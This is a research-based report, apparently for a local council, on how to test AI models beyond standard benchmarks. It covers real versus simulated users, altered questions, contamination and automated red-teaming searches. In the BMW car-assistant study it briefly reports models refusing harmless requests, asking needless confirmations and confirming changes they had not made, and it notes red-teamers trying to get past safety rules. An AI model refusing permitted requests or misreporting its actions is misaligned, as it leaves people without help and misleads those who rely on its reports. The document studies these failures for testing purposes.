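Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and today's models are much better. The experiment has other limits. The participants weren't ill, so they didn't feel a real patient's worry and couldn't notice a symptom the description left out. They had also read the doctors' text and could use its wording, which may have made their messages clearer than those of real patients. All of them lived in the UK, and the scenarios covered common conditions.

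Most studies of newer models have no human participants, so they can't measure the whole gap. Fraile Navarro and colleagues show that 2026 models handle patients' wording well when given all the facts. They also found signs that models now try to get missing facts. Of the models' prose replies, 60% gave advice that depended on something the patient would have to check or report, and 37% included at least one direct question. A test that marks only the first reply gives no credit for a question, even if the patient's answer would have settled the matter.

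Asking good questions is a large part of a doctor's skill. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's own account and a well-formed clinical question the "preformulation gap". It cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. Prepared test questions usually leave out the work of questioning the patient, because the question writer has already chosen the relevant facts.

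Some models are still weak at working out what to ask. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) compared language models with resident physicians (doctors in specialist training) on 60 difficult cases. Both could exchange up to 20 turns with a simulated patient before giving a diagnosis. The residents were right in 48% of cases and the models in 27%, and the residents needed about 40% fewer turns. The model that used the fewest turns stopped after five and was right 25% of the time. Because the cases were difficult and the patients were simulated, the result doesn't show how often models fail in ordinary consultations. But it suggests that knowing medicine and knowing what to ask are separate abilities.

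Answering this question directly requires testing with people. Syfrah (2025), a website that reproduces trial registrations, lists a randomised trial in mainland China with a planned enrolment of 6,360 adults. The trial finished in July 2025, but the registration contains no results. Participants read one of 48 short cases and made a first guess, then answered again after using DeepSeek's v3 model, its r1 model or a search engine. The first guess is a useful addition to the British design because it shows whether the tool improved each person's answer or made it worse.

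Newer models have therefore probably reduced the loss during the conversation, by asking more questions and handling vaguer messages. There is less reason to think they have reduced the loss afterwards, which depends on whether people recognise and use a correct suggestion. Offering fewer and better suggestions would help, but a higher score on prepared questions doesn't show that a model does this. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models would close the gap or widen it.

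### Requests that arrive in pieces

Prepared questions usually put all the details into one message. A resident might instead write "i need a parking permit", then "its for my carer", then "she comes twice a week in her own car". An assistant that assumes from the first message that the resident wants a resident's permit may keep that assumption even after the later messages contradict it.

Laban and colleagues tested this in 2025 by splitting complete instructions into pieces and having a simulated user reveal them over several turns. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) summarises the result as a performance drop of about 30% for all the models tested, compared with getting the full instruction at once. The models got the same information either way, so missing facts can't explain the drop. Laban and colleagues attributed it mainly to the models becoming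 less reliable over several turns.

*Intent Mismatch* objects that the simulated users were unusually passive and didn't correct the model's wrong assumptions. A real resident who got a page about residents' permits might well reply, "no, it's for someone who visits me". The paper attributes most of the failures to a mismatch between what the user means and what the model takes the message to mean. It shows that rewriting the user's messages to make the intention explicit recovers much of the lost performance without changing the model that answers. This supports the view that the models could do the tasks, but it doesn't show how often real users would have corrected them.

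Training can also recover much of the loss. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five models, including small Llama models. On the early turns, the models learned from examples to hold off answering while information was missing. On the last turn, they learned to match the answer they would have given if all the information had come in one message. The paper concludes that this kind of failure is "largely closeable". It ran ten simulated conversations for each of roughly 100 instructions per task. The improvement appeared in all five models and on two kinds of task outside the training.

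Such training solves an easier problem than the one Bean and colleagues observed. In the split-instruction test, a model that waits always receives the missing information. In nine of the 30 medical conversations, participants never provided the missing information, because they didn't know which symptoms mattered. A model that has learned only to wait would still fail these participants, because they need it to ask for what is missing.

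A council could check for both problems with its existing questions. It could split the parking question into three messages and see whether the assistant still reaches the right answer, then leave one message out and see whether the assistant asks for the missing information.

### Personal history

Two people can send the same words and get different replies, because many chatbots use information from a person's earlier conversations or searches. Developers usually test a model one question at a time, without any of this information.

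In *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) compared such a test with the replies real users get. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States and asked them to paste 13 prompts into their own accounts and copy the replies into a survey. The models were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Nine prompts asked for recommendations, such as films or restaurants. Two came from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and two from ETHICS, a test of moral judgement. They also sent the same prompts directly to the same models, with no account attached.

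Replies varied more between users' accounts than between repeated direct runs on all nine recommendation prompts. When the prompt asked for companies, direct runs recommended Tesla 93% of the time, compared with 35% for users' accounts. Variety is harmless in a list of companies and may be the purpose of personalisation, but it also appeared where there was only one right answer. Users' accounts gave all four possible answers to one MMLU question on medicine. The researchers deliberately picked four knowledge and ethics questions whose answers already varied in direct runs, so these questions can't show how often personal history changes a factual reply.

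Since every participant pasted the same text, differences in wording can't explain the results. Personal history is a likely cause, but the standing instructions that commercial chatbots add, which a direct run doesn't include, could also be one. Running the prompts through new accounts with no history would have separated these two causes.

To test more questions, Wang and colleagues ran 514 MMLU questions for ten simulated users, placing either past conversations or an invented user profile before each question. With past conversations, GPT-4o mini gave at least one answer that hadn't appeared in ten direct runs for 23% of the questions. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figure was 25%. Another ten direct runs would probably also have produced some new answers, so part of this is ordinary randomness. Overall scores give clearer evidence of an effect, because in some conditions every simulated user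 of Gemini scored lower than any of the direct runs. The spread in scores between simulated users was comparable to the 3.7 points that separated the first and fifth models on a public ranking.

The council's assistant would have this problem only if it remembered residents or used earlier messages in the same conversation. If it did, a team could ask its 50 questions after several different exchanges, such as a long one about a disputed parking fine, and check that the answers about permits stayed the same.

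### How far can a simulated user stand in for a person?

The experiments on split instructions and personal history both used simulated users because it is hard to recruit people for thousands of conversations. The value of simulated users depends on whether they behave like real people in the ways that affect the results.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports the largest comparison of real and simulated users. It compared 451 people with 31 simulators built on language models, using 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote in too uniform a style and rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulators also gave consistently more favourable feedback than people did, so a team that relied on that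 feedback would overestimate how good its assistant was.

A simulator can also make models look worse than they would with people. *Intent Mismatch* argues that this happened in the split-instruction test because the simulated users did not correct mistakes. The simulators in the τ-bench comparison made agents look better. The size and direction of the error depend on the task and the simulator's instructions, so no single correction, such as subtracting ten points from every simulated score, would work for both tests.

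Judging simulated conversations one at a time may not reveal how they differ from real ones. Ten polite, complete messages can each look like something a person would write, even if none sounds confused or annoyed. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) therefore puts simulated users into the same situations as real ones, labels both sets of conversations on eight features and compares how often each feature occurs in each set. Using about 1,000 real conversations from 16 kinds of use, it found that simulated users missed some behaviour specific to particular kinds of use, so a simulator that works for booking travel might poorly represent a resident with a housing problem.

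An average score can also hide which users the assistant fails. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites research in which tests with simulated users poorly predicted how well agents worked with real people and hid differences between demographic groups. This is a serious weakness for a council, because residents who write in a second language or have trouble describing their situation may depend most on a good reply, and a fluent simulator is unlikely to represent them.

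Some evidence also supports using simulated users. In the study of personal history, giving the model an invented profile produced recommendations at least as varied as those real users got, while direct runs produced far less variety. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should add simulated users to their standard tests and calibrate them with data from real users. Matching the amount of variety is only a first step, because a simulator's replies could vary as much as real ones but in the wrong ways. In the medical experiment, the simulations also came closer than the full-scenario test to people's success at naming conditions, but not at choosing a course of action.

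Simulated users are more useful for finding failures than for estimating how common they are. If an assistant fails a cooperative simulated user who answers every question clearly, it will probably fail many real users too, and the team can read the conversation to find out why. Success with the same simulated user is much weaker evidence that the assistant will help real ones, who may be vaguer, give up sooner or misread the reply. Before relying on a simulator's score, a team needs to compare it with results from at least a small sample of real conversations.

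Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest a simpler option for some tests, writing the user's answers beforehand. The assistant can ask how long the symptoms have lasted or what kind of permit the resident has, and the tester supplies the prepared answer. The assistant then gets credit for asking, and the test avoids the simulator's habits, although the script can't cover every question the assistant might ask. It also doesn't test what the user decides in the end. To test that, the council would have to give a few residents a situation instead of a question, let them use the assistant, and then ask what they would do about the permit.

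## What do altered and unfamiliar questions reveal?

A resident asks the council's assistant, "My permit runs out on 30 June. Can I renew it on 10 June?" Residents can renew in the four weeks before expiry, so the window opens on 2 June and the right answer is yes. The assistant might say yes for at least three reasons. It may have found the rule and counted the days, which is what the council wants it to do. It may have learned this question and its answer during training. Or it may have relied on the question's wording, since the answer to FAQ questions that begin "Can I" is usually yes.

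An assistant can give the same reply through competence, memory or cues in the question. To tell these apart, a tester has to change the question so that each would lead to a different reply. Residents also word their questions differently, but their wording usually changes several things at once.

### Memorised answers

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. Developers train language models largely on text from the web, where a popular test spreads as people copy, discuss, translate and paraphrase it. A published answer key becomes less useful over time because each new generation of models has had more chances to learn it. The council's FAQ page is also on the web, so contamination could even cause a wrong answer if the underlying model learned an old version from when the window was only two weeks.

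There are three main ways to detect contamination. A developer can search the training data for long runs of words from the test, but this misses paraphrases and translations, and outsiders rarely have the data. An outsider can give the model the first half of a question and see whether it continues with the exact second half. An exact match is strong evidence of contamination, but a mismatch proves little, because a model can learn an answer without being able to recite the question. The third way is to compare scores on the published questions with scores on new ones of the same difficulty.

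Suppose a model has memorised a share c of a test's answers, spread evenly over easy and hard questions, and would get a share a of the questions right without memory. It scores c + (1 − c)a on the published test and a on a new test of equal difficulty, so the difference is c(1 − a). With c = 0.3 and a = 0.7, the model scores 79% on the old questions and 70% on the new ones. With a = 0.95, the same memorisation adds only 1.5 points. Contamination therefore inflates a strong model's score less but is harder to detect, and a small drop on new questions doesn't show that few answers leaked.

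### Cues in the answer options

The answer options in multiple-choice questions provide additional cues. In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) showed three models only the four answer options from medical exam questions. The models picked the right one about 40–50% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

The researchers had told the models to recall the answer from training if they could, but the models' written reasoning shows that they also reached answers in other ways. GPT-5-mini worked out from options that included a foot brace, an operation and reassurance that the patient was probably a baby with a turned-in foot, and it correctly chose reassurance. In another case, the hidden question was how quickly a gel called alginate sets. GPT-5-mini thought instead of a question about how long a muscle relaxant lasts and picked "3-4 mins", which happened to be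 right. The score therefore mixes memory, inference from the options and luck.

Removing the answer options also removes any cues they contain. In *ROUNDS* (2026), seven models averaged 76.9% on medical questions with answer options and 57.0% without them. Ordinary guessing accounts for about half of this gap, since models that knew 57% of the answers and guessed the rest from four options would score about 68% (0.57 + 0.43 × 0.25). The other half could come from eliminating weak options, from cues, or from stricter marking of answers in the models' own words.

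### Changing the permit question

The table shows several changes to the council's question. The original options in the multiple-choice version were 10 May, 20 May, 10 June and 10 July.

| Change | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | My permit runs out on 30 June. Can I renew it on 10 June? | Yes |
| New names and numbers | Priya's permit runs out on 30 September. Can she renew it on 12 September? | Yes |
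| Irrelevant fact | My permit runs out on 30 June. Last year I renewed it two weeks late. Can I renew it on 10 June? | Yes |
| Right option replaced | My permit runs out on 30 June. When can I renew it: 10 May, 20 May, none of the other answers, or 10 July? | None of the other answers |
| Smallest edit that reverses the answer | My permit runs out on 30 June. Can I renew it on 10 May? | No |
| Fresh question | I'll be away for the last three weeks of my permit. Can I renew it before I go? | Yes, in the week before leaving |
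| New topic | My garden waste subscription runs out on 30 June. Can I renew it on 10 June? (Its window is two weeks.) | No |
| New language | The original question in Polish | Yes |

Two methods from 2020 helped to establish this kind of testing for language software. *CheckList*, by Ribeiro and colleagues, includes three types of test. The first consists of simple questions that any working system should answer correctly. The second changes the input in ways that should not affect the output, and the third changes it in ways that should shift the output in a known direction. Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, in which experts make small edits to test examples, usually reversing the right answer.

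A tester needs both changes that keep the correct answer the same and changes that alter it. An assistant that says yes to everything would pass the versions with new numbers and an irrelevant fact, and would fail only the version with the date changed to 10 May.

### New numbers and irrelevant facts

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made the first two changes on a large scale. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, and wrote 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. For 21 of the 25 models tested, the score on the original problems was above the centre of the scores on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The researchers suggested contamination as one explanation.

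Mirzadeh and colleagues also added facts that sounded relevant but were not. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Scores fell by as much as 65% on problems like this, and showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem generally didn't help. They hypothesised that language models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

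The evidence from new names and numbers is weaker than it first looked. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models, treating results from the 50 versions of each problem as related. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, and accounting for this removed the effect in four of the eight. For two models, the researchers found no explanation except patterns learned in training.

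The council could easily make the same mistake. Counting back four weeks from 30 September is as easy as from 30 June, but counting back from 14 March also requires knowing how long February is. If the assistant failed on the March version, the harder arithmetic could be the cause, so the council could not conclude that the assistant had memorised the June answer. A drop in accuracy after changing the numbers is evidence of memorising only when the new numbers are no harder and the drop appears across many questions.

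Długosz and colleagues left out the problems with irrelevant facts, on which the largest drops were too big to be due to chance. Newer models seem to handle such problems much better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports tests on the same 100 problems with seven kinds of change, each at increasing strength. Distracting material made performance collapse only for GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

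Leading models also handle changes to harder mathematics problems well. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 transformations to problems from AIME, a competition for strong school students in the United States. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, lost far more, and some fell to zero on certain transformations. But several transformations distort the text, for example by running it up and down the page, so a model may fail because it can't read the problem. All the models did relatively well on transformations that only replaced words.

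The older weakness has therefore shrunk in the best models, but a council that runs a small, cheap model can't assume that its assistant has improved as much.

An added fact may also be relevant to the person reading it, because people usually mention things they think matter. A resident who says they renewed late last year may be worried about a penalty. An assistant would be wrong to answer no because of last year's delay, but not to address that worry before answering yes.

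### Replacing the right option

Replacing "10 June" with "none of the other answers" leaves the rule and the dates unchanged. An assistant that remembers "10 June", or picks whichever date looks most plausible, will answer incorrectly.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 medical exam questions from MedQA and replaced each correct answer with "none of the other answers". A clinician checked the edited questions, and the researchers kept the 68 for which the new option was correct. Six models, instructed to reason step by step, answered both versions. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama 3.3 70B from 55 to 29. The other three models lost between 18 and 25 correct answers each.

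Picking "none" is harder than picking the right treatment from a list, because a model has to be confident that every other option is wrong rather than just see that one fits better than the others. Bedi and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that a model that truly reasons should score the same on both versions because the medical reasoning is the same. The study also had no doctors answer both versions, so it can't show how much people's scores would have fallen.

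The edit can also make a question ambiguous. Many exam questions ask for the most appropriate next step, and without the best option, the second best may be defensible. This seems to be common, since 32 of the 100 edited questions did not make the final set after the clinician's check. A study that edited thousands of questions without such a check would probably count some reasonable answers as errors.

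Several 2026 studies show that newer models still have this problem:

- Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, replaced the right option in 2,382 medical items. Accuracy fell for 21 of 23 model configurations, including Qwen3.8-27B, which dropped from 78.6% to 68.4%.
- Cocchieri and colleagues asked each question in seven forms. GPT-5-mini scored about 90% on most of them but 64% when "None of the provided options" was correct.
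- Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the right option without adding "none", and told models to abstain if no option was appropriate. GPT-5.4 still chose an option on 64% of these MedQA questions and Claude Opus 4.7 on 81%.

The first two studies probably understate what current models can do. Du and colleagues made every model answer without step-by-step reasoning, and Cocchieri and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini with little reasoning to save money. In the 2025 study, the two models built for reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least.

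The instructions matter too. When Handler and colleagues told the models to abstain unless they were highly confident, GPT-5.4's rate of choosing a wrong option fell from 64% to 42%, and Claude Opus 4.7's from 81% to 65%. For four of the five models, the stricter instruction lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point on questions that did have a right option. The fifth, Grok 3, improved most on the unanswerable questions but lost more accuracy on the answerable ones.

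Residents don't give the assistant a list of options, but its search can create a similar situation by returning five passages that don't contain the answer. The council could test for this by temporarily removing the renewal rule from the documents and asking the question again. The assistant should then say it can't find the rule. If it still says yes, it is relying on memory or guessing.

### Edits that reverse the answer

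Changing "10 June" to "10 May" is a more direct test. If the assistant says yes to both, its first answer didn't depend on the date as it should have, and its second is wrong however the question is read. An assistant that always says yes can't get both right. One that guesses at random would get one such pair right 25% of the time, but all of five pairs only about 0.1% of the time.

In *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025) tested edits that reverse the correct answer, using a task so simple that difficulty should hardly matter. They asked seven open-weight models whether a word or number was in a short list, for example whether "apple" is in {pear, plum, apple, raspberry}. They also asked the same question with the item removed from the list. The study used more than 60 million prompts, covering every ordering of 22 lists and thousands of ways of asking the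 question.

The models answered correctly 94.7% to 99.9% of the time. When the item was no longer on the list, the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, still said it was there in 5.7% of cases, while most of the larger models did so in well under 1%. Five of the seven models made this mistake more often than they accepted an unrelated word.

The order of the items in a list also affected the answers, although it should not. Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered whether "East" was in a list of hearts, clubs and spades, but got it wrong when the list was hearts, spades and clubs. The share of questions with a wrong answer in at least one order was much higher than the overall error rate.

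Hergert and colleagues conclude that language models lack a robust concept of a set. The errors do show that the models don't simply check each item in turn. But people would also make mistakes over thousands of such questions, and the study didn't test any people. The models also had to answer in one word, without working through the list, and none had more than 70 billion parameters. The results are a poor guide to current leading models, which can check a list item by item before replying.

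### Fresh questions and applied rules

The question about going away for three weeks uses the same rule without repeating the original sentence, so a memorised reply is unlikely to help. Mirzadeh and colleagues mention a similar arithmetic test, GSM1K, whose problems match those in GSM8K in style and complexity but are not public. Fresh questions are hard to match to the originals, and if they happen to be harder, a competent model's score will drop and the tester may blame contamination.

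Fresh questions can also ask for a different use of the same knowledge. An assistant may explain the four-week rule correctly and still tell a resident to renew on 10 May. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why this matters. A short exam can test a person because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a few questions will reveal it. The researchers call a set of questions a keystone if anyone who misunderstands the concept in a human way would get at least one wrong. A model that misunderstands the concept in a different way could still answer them all correctly, which the researchers call potemkin understanding.

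To measure this, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly:

- When asked to write an example that met certain conditions, they failed 40% of the time.
- When asked to edit an example so that it fitted or didn't fit the concept, they also failed 40% of the time.
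- When asked whether an example fitted the concept, individual models were wrong between 24% and 33% of the time, where guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. (The paper reports double these error rates, so that 1 means chance.)

In one case GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then put "soft" in a gap that had to rhyme with "out". When asked separately, it correctly answered that the two words don't rhyme.

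The experiment clearly shows that a model can define a concept well and still misapply it. It is less clear that people differ from models in this way, because no group of people did the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but some tasks were harder than rhyming. A student who can define the sunk cost fallacy, for example, may well misjudge whether a Reddit post is an example of it.

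The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the study's results are mixed on whether newer ones do better. When models judged examples they had written, GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time and the reasoning model o3-mini 1%. But in another automatic test, in which models answered related questions and then graded the answers, o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o.

The comparison with people matters less for the council than for the theory. If the assistant explains the rule and then approves 10 May, a resident gets bad advice, even if a tired clerk might have done the same. The comparison matters for explaining why the assistant failed, or for claiming that an exam for people is a poor test for machines.

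### New topics, new languages and "out of distribution"

The garden waste question looks almost identical to the original, but its two-week window makes the right answer no. An assistant that answers yes may be applying the parking rule to everything, or its search may have found the wrong page. The Polish version changes only the language. An assistant that fails it may have misunderstood the question, searched English documents with Polish words, or found the right passage and explained it badly. Neither failure proves that the assistant can't apply a renewal rule, so the tester should check which passages the search found before drawing a conclusion.

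Handler and colleagues repeated their experiment with questions from AfriMed-QA, a collection from medical schools in several African countries. They chose it because it covers diseases and working conditions that are under-represented in other tests and in many models' training data. With the right option removed, the five models chose a wrong one on 53–82% of questions, almost the same as the 55–81% on the American questions. Either the models' tendency to always choose an option carries over to new settings, or the African questions were more familiar to the models than the researchers expected. We can't tell which from this result, because nobody outside the companies knows what the models were trained on.

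The term "out-of-distribution" is generally hard to apply to language models. Statisticians use it for data that come from a different probability distribution than the training data. If a program was trained on a known set of 50,000 X-rays from one hospital, a tester can check whether images from another hospital differ, but no outsider can make that comparison for a language model trained on trillions of undisclosed words. A distribution also describes a source of questions, so a single odd question is not enough to show that the source has changed.

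Even a tester with access to the training data would have to decide how similar two questions must be to count as the same. The exact wording of "My permit runs out on 30 June. Can I renew it on 10 June?" may never have appeared before, but thousands of questions about deadlines and dates certainly have. Two researchers can therefore agree on what the training data contains and still disagree about whether a test is out-of-distribution, because one compares the wording and the other compares the type of reasoning.

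A more useful label specifies what the questions are new compared with. Mancoridis and colleagues took some of their poems from competitions held after each model's training ended, so those poems were new by date but not in form. The council can likewise report one score for questions on topics that nobody used while building the assistant, such as the canal mooring, and another for questions in languages that nobody tried. A low score on either would show where the earlier results are no longer a guide to performance, but finding out why would require the more controlled changes or a deliberate search for failures.

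## What do questions chosen to cause failure reveal?

The council could look for questions that its assistant gets wrong, rather than alter questions it already has. A member of staff can try to make the assistant fail, for example with the earlier question about a refund of permit fees. A program can write questions, score the replies and use the scores to decide what to ask next. Or the council can collect several hundred questions, put them to some model and keep only those that the model gets wrong.

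All three practices produce what people call adversarial questions, but these questions support different conclusions. If the council's assistant fails a question today, the failure reveals a fault in it. A question included in a test set because another model failed it last year may reveal nothing about the council's assistant.

Red-teaming, which New York's auditors recommended, is a structured search for faults. Red-teamers often try to get past a system's safety rules, but they can also find ordinary failures, such as wrong answers, misread requests and needless refusals.

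### People who try to make the assistant fail

Non-experts can find questions that make a model fail. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) describes a dataset written by non-specialists who tried to make a language model misclassify their examples. The paper calls these writers "remarkably creative" at finding weaknesses. An example was valid only if another person would still classify it correctly. This check matters because a question that people also get wrong may just be a bad question.

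Penn State's *Lay intuition as effective at jailbreaking AI chatbots as technical methods* describes a competition to draw biased answers from AI systems. Fifty-two people submitted 75 prompts, with screenshots of replies from eight models. When the researchers ran the prompts on several models, 53 of the prompts produced similar results again. In the winning entry, models consistently rated people with clear skin as more trustworthy than people with acne, and people with high cheekbones as more employable than people with low cheekbones. The researchers concluded that plain questions worked as well as experts' technical methods. Some contestants asked about niche subjects they knew well, where a biased answer is easier to recognise.

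Contestants chose which prompts to submit, and 53 of the 75 they submitted held up. That share doesn't show how often people who look for bias find it, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the study by Tolsdorf and colleagues, in which ordinary users often failed to find the problems they expected.

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) counted unsuccessful attempts as well as successful ones. They had 71 students, most with no red-teaming experience, test a shopping assistant for faults such as invented specifications, ignored budgets and unfounded certainty that a charger will work with a laptop. Each student spent 12 minutes testing without AI help and 12 minutes with three AI agents that suggested questions, pointed out possible failures and drafted reports. About half had the help first.

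| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 11 of 248 | 51 of 310 |
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Different approaches tried per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Different kinds of failure targeted per student | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Even so, 35 of the 71 students did not succeed in either session, although their classmates succeeded 62 times against the same assistant. So if one or two people look for failures and find none, that is weak evidence that an assistant is sound.

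Twenty-four students said the suggested questions helped them think of things they might not have thought of themselves. Six said the suggestions narrowed what they tried, including one who wondered whether seeing examples early "might have constrained my thought process". As a group, the students tried the same approaches with and without suggestions, so the suggestions led more students to use them but added no new ones. A council could probably get most of the benefit by asking testers to write down their own ideas before seeing any suggestions.

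Students checked the AI's verdicts less than they should have. The agent that looked for failures reported a failure in 275 of the 310 exchanges, although only 51 attempts counted as successful, and some students complained that it flagged harmless replies. Yet in 264 of the 275 cases, the student recorded the same kind of failure as the agent, and students submitted 150 of 160 reports without editing the AI's draft. With the AI's help, they also rated 43% of exchanges as high or critical in severity, compared with 14% without it. A team that wants to count failures needs someone to judge the replies before seeing the AI's verdict.

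### A search guided by scores

A program can try far more questions than a class of students can. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for questions that cause failures. The researchers used it on several systems, including a BMW assistant that helps drivers find restaurants, bars and other places. Three of the four researchers work for BMW.

They describe a driver's request by 13 features. Six concern its content: the type of place, cuisine, price, rating, parking and payment. Four concern style, such as politeness, slang and how indirectly the driver asks. The other three imitate hesitant speech and faulty speech recognition by dropping words, adding fillers such as "hm", or replacing words with others that sound the same. These features have 11,664,000 combinations, and at five seconds each it would take 675 days to test them all. The search tries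 only a small fraction of them:

1. The program picks 20 combinations at random and removes details that make no sense, such as a cuisine for a car repair shop.
2. A language model turns each combination into a request of up to 12 words, such as "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4".
3. The assistant replies, and the program gives each reply two scores from 0 to 1, one for the wording and one for how well the suggested places match the request.
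4. The program favours the requests with the lowest scores and recombines their features. A request for an Italian restaurant rated 4 and one for a German bar rated 5 might produce one for an Italian bar rated 5. It also changes a few features at random.
5. It tests the new requests, discards near-duplicates, keeps the most promising ones and repeats step 4 until time runs out.

A reply fails if either score is below 0.75. During the search, the program uses the scores themselves, because a reply that scores 0.8 is closer to failure than one that scores 1 and so helps the program choose where to look next. Jones and colleagues similarly used near misses to forecast rare failures.

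The score for wording is 0.55R + 0.30D + 0.15F, where R is relevance, D is directness and F is whether the reply offers a next step. A language model grades each on a three-point scale. The weights come from ratings by ten people at BMW. If the three grades count as 1, 0.5 and 0, a fully relevant but long-winded reply that offers a next step scores 0.55 + 0 + 0.15 = 0.70 and fails. A driver who got the right restaurant probably wouldn't consider this reply a failure, though BMW may well want to know about such replies.

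The grading model also makes mistakes. Its F1 score against people's judgements was 0.71, where 1 would be perfect. Since the search selects requests that lead to low scores, it will also tend to pick those whose replies the grader marks too harshly.

Sorokin and colleagues compared STELLAR with a random search and a combinatorial method that covers combinations of four features, giving each the same amount of time. Across all their experiments, STELLAR found 2.5 times as many failures as the other methods on average, and up to 4.3 times as many. In the experiment on malicious requests, the combinatorial method did about as well as the random search, which fits Hamlet and Taylor's conclusion that merely covering every category does little.

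The researchers sorted the failures of BMW's navigation assistant into nine types. In some, the assistant said there were no Thai cafés nearby when there was one, answered a garbled request in German, or told the driver to apply the filter "payment:card". An expert with seven years' experience of testing such systems found all nine types realistic and most of them severe. Testers had already seen six of them often, and a seventh in a different form. The two new types were misinterpreted names of places and technical instructions meant for the system.

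STELLAR found 83% of the misinterpreted names and 60% of the technical instructions, and the paper concludes that it is especially good at finding these two uncommon types. Only the result for names clearly supports this, because a method that finds 2.5 times as many failures as each of two rivals would find about 56% (2.5/4.5) of any type through volume alone.

### Searching for different failures

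A search that follows low scores tends to keep finding the same fault. If the assistant handles slang badly, the program may spend most of its time writing slang. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, tried to prevent this by keeping an archive of failures already found. The program gives each new request an extra score for how much its text differs from those in the archive. It also regularly replaces some of its least promising requests with new ones. It either picks the replacements at random or, in the "greedy" version, generates several candidates and takes the one least like those in the archive.

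The table compares the methods on the BMW navigation assistant, where each had two hours per run, and on all five systems in the study. The researchers measured variety by grouping similar failures and counting the groups each method reached.

| Method | Failures per run, BMW navigation | Share of failure groups reached, five systems |
|---|---|---|
| STELLAR | 196 | 72% |
| Diversity search, random replacement | 143 | 77% |
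| Diversity search, greedy replacement | 147 | 78% |
| Combinatorial | 122 | 73% |
| Random | 125 | 78% |

The greedy version found a quarter fewer failures than STELLAR on the navigation assistant, and the overall variety of its failures only matched that of random sampling. The variety comparison is slightly unfair to the greedy version because the researchers used equal-sized samples of each method's failures. A method that finds more failures in the same time might reach more groups in total.

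The study also covered assistants that control a car's windows, lights, heating and fan. Each request has a known correct end state, so the program can compare this with the actual result and check that nothing else has changed. On BMW's prototype, guided search was significantly better than the unguided methods with only one of three models, GPT-4o. With GPT-5, random sampling found about 32 failures per run and the greedy diversity search found about 29.

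With a BMW expert, the researchers sorted the GPT-5 failures into six types, here with the most common first:

- The assistant carries out only part of the request.
- It leaves something off when the driver wanted it on.
- It asks for confirmation that it doesn't need.
- It changes something the driver didn't mention.
- It confirms a change that it hasn't made.
- It refuses a harmless request, such as one to "kill the fan", perhaps because it takes the slang for a threat.

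The expert considered all six realistic, but some of the examples are debatable. One driver asked the car to "drop the temperature 25 degrees". The assistant asked whether to set it to 25°C, and the paper counts this as an unnecessary question. Lowering the temperature by 25 degrees would be absurd, but checking what the driver meant seems reasonable. In another example, the request said "turn the headlights", without "on" or "off". The headlights were off, and the assistant was marked wrong for not switching them on. The driver probably meant "on", but the request is still ambiguous. When a program deliberately corrupts a request, someone has to check that the expected answer still follows from it.

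### From single errors to recurring weaknesses

A list of 200 failed questions is hard to act on. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding errors and grouping them into failure modes, meaning patterns of error that probably share a cause. The method uses only questions with checkable answers. A language model writes and verifies them using web searches and code.

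The search starts from existing test questions and alternates between two strategies. A broad strategy asks about topics unlike those it has covered, and a local one makes small changes to an earlier question. To choose which question to develop next, the program calculates

p + β√(ln N / n)

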